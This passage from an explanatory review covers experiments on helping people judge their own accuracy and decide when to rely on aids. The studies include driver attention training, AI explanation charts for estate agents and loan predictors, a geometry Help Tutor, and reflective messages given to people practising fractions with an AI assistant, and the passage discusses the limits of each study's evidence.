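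Among the trained drivers, 20% of glances away from the road lasted longer than two seconds, compared with 36% among the untrained drivers. The trained drivers also rated their attention to the road lower, even though it was better. On a measure of bias that put estimates and results on a common scale, only the untrained drivers overestimated themselves. The part of the Brier score that reflects sensitivity was about the same in both groups (0.04 with training and 0.05 without).

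The remedy seems to have corrected bias and left sensitivity unchanged, but the evidence for both is weak. Each driver rated only four drives, which is too few to measure sensitivity well. The part of the Brier score that should reflect a mismatch between confidence and accuracy also didn't improve. Unverricht measured bias with one questionnaire at the end and the Brier score with ratings after each drive, so the drivers may have become more accurate about the session as a whole but not about individual drives.

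### Seeing how the aid reasons

People can also become less sure of themselves without learning anything about their own accuracy. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, by von Zahn and colleagues, reports two experiments with professionals. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of apartments, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 10%. In the second, finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. Participants could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI without seeing its answer.

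Before starting, half the participants saw charts of how the AI generally used each piece of information, such as how its predicted price changed with an apartment's living space. The others got only an outline of how the AI worked. Nobody found out how accurate they or the AI had been until the end.

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agents' overestimate of their own accuracy | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
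| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error in final prices | €335,426 | €183,929 |
| Loan predictors' overestimate of their own accuracy | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Loans handed to the AI | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Correct final loan predictions | 63.2% | 66.0% |

The estate agents did not become reliably better at pricing apartments. Their confidence fell from 54% to 44%, while their accuracy was 11% without the charts and 14% with them. The researchers also had agents decide on one apartment before seeing any details of it. If the charts had taught the agents how to price apartments, their own predictions should have improved for that apartment too, but they didn't. The charts seem to have helped mainly by leading agents to give up cases they would have got badly wrong.

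Among the loan predictors, confidence fell only in those who said the AI's approach differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt their own method when they see an AI give weight to something they had ignored. This is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign people to agree or disagree with the AI, and those who saw a difference may already have been more thoughtful or less sure of themselves. An experimenter could test the explanation by showing people charts chosen to match or contradict their method.

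The disagreement also has to be a good reason for experts to doubt their own method. Charts of a badly trained AI could make an expert lose confidence in a sound method and give the AI work that the expert would do better.

The loan experiment also measured whether people became better at telling easy cases from hard ones. In an earlier test, similar participants got 80.5% of the easier loans right and 46.2% of the harder ones. The charts lowered confidence from 69.8% to 66.2% on the easier loans and from 67.5% to 61.0% on the harder ones. The difference in confidence therefore grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points. This is a real gain in sensitivity, but a small one compared with the difference in accuracy of about 34 points. People were also already underconfident on the easier loans, and the charts made this worse.

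Better self-judgement also explains only part of the increase in delegation. The researchers estimate that it accounted for about 23% of the increase among estate agents, while greater trust in the AI accounted for about 31%. Even without the charts, agents put their own accuracy at 54% and the AI's at 64% on average, yet they kept more than half the apartments, so something besides these estimates must have influenced them. With the charts, the agents' final prices were still much less accurate than if they had left every apartment to the AI, whose average error was €113,524.

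### Coaching people on when to ask

The remaining remedy is to change how people ask for help. The Help Tutor is a program that comments on how students use hints while they work, for example when they click straight through to the answer or keep guessing instead of asking. In *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) added it to a commercial geometry tutor. Logs from tutors of this kind had shown that students avoided hints after repeated errors.

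In a first study with 58 students, those with the Help Tutor used hints more deliberately. A second study, with 67 students, added lessons on how to ask for help and exercises in judging whether one needs it, and found the same improvement. But the students did not learn more geometry. In a classroom evaluation of the fuller package, students knew more about good ways to seek help but were no better at using help in exercises on paper.

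In *The Help Tutor*, a page about the project, Roll, Aleven and McLaren responded by questioning what such coaching should focus on and how useful the hints were. A student who asks at the right moment gains little from a hint they can't understand. The coaching may also have taught the wrong habits. Avoiding help is sometimes associated with better learning, as in the later study that Almeda and colleagues cite, so a program that always discourages students from avoiding help could be discouraging some sensible choices.

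Maier and colleagues tried similar coaching with an AI assistant in August 2026, in the experiment where 704 people practised fractions. After each practice problem, some participants saw a message, which might point out that the assistant had done the working and the participant had only read it. The messages never said whether an answer was right or told people to ask for less help. Other participants got fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help, and some had both the messages and this scoring.

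| | No AI | AI only | AI and messages | AI and points | AI and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems where people asked for the complete answer | – | 18% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Score on the test without AI | 65% | 62% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| Questions right beyond what people predicted (of 6) | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| AUC of confidence ratings | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

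People who got messages were about as likely as those with the AI alone to ask for a complete answer at least once, but less likely to do so repeatedly. After asking for one complete answer, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without messages. The points led people to use the assistant on fewer problems, but did not reliably reduce requests for complete answers or raise test scores.

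The effects of the messages are fairly uncertain. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the direction they predicted, and the usual 95% intervals for both main effects just reach zero. The messages also brought people only to about the level of those who had practised without any AI.

The messages did not detectably improve self-judgement, as neither the error in people's predictions nor the AUC of their confidence ratings differed significantly between the groups. The messages are unlikely to have changed prediction error by more than half a question compared with the AI alone. The evidence on AUC is much weaker, because the test had only six questions and the researchers could calculate an AUC only for the 401 people who got some right and some wrong. The messages could have raised the average AUC by as much as 0.14, or slightly lowered it.

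The messages contained no information about how accurate anyone was, so it makes sense that they changed requests without changing self-judgement. People may already have known that they could do fractions and needed only a reminder that they were there to practise. Similarly, telling operators how often they have called the aid could change how often they call it without helping them see which aircraft they are likely to get wrong.

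In every group, people scored higher than they had predicted, by between half a question and almost one question out of six. So even people who have just used an AI are not always overconfident. Moore and Healy found that people underestimate themselves on easy tasks, which may explain this result, since most participants got more than half the questions right. Lowering these participants' confidence, for example by warning them that people tend to overrate themselves, would have made their estimates worse.

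### Which effects last?

Most of these experiments followed people for less than an hour. Ma and colleagues stopped giving feedback before the main task, and its effect lasted through at least the next 20 cases. Von Zahn and colleagues showed their charts only at the start, but the charts still affected how people divided up 30 loans in a session that lasted 47 minutes on average. In the fractions experiment, participants scored better on a test taken immediately after the messages stopped, but nobody tested them again.

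Two effects lasted much longer. Roll and colleagues found that students who had used the Help Tutor asked for help more deliberately over the following month, while learning new geometry topics without its comments. Unverricht cites earlier research in which drivers trained with FOCAL still took fewer long glances away from the road up to four months later.

Both are lasting changes in what people do. None of these studies checked whether people still judged themselves better weeks later, and a single correction may not stay accurate. Suppose an operator learns in January to take 20 points off every estimate, based on their skill at the time. If they then leave most of the labelling to the aid and get out of practice, they may need to take off 30 by summer.
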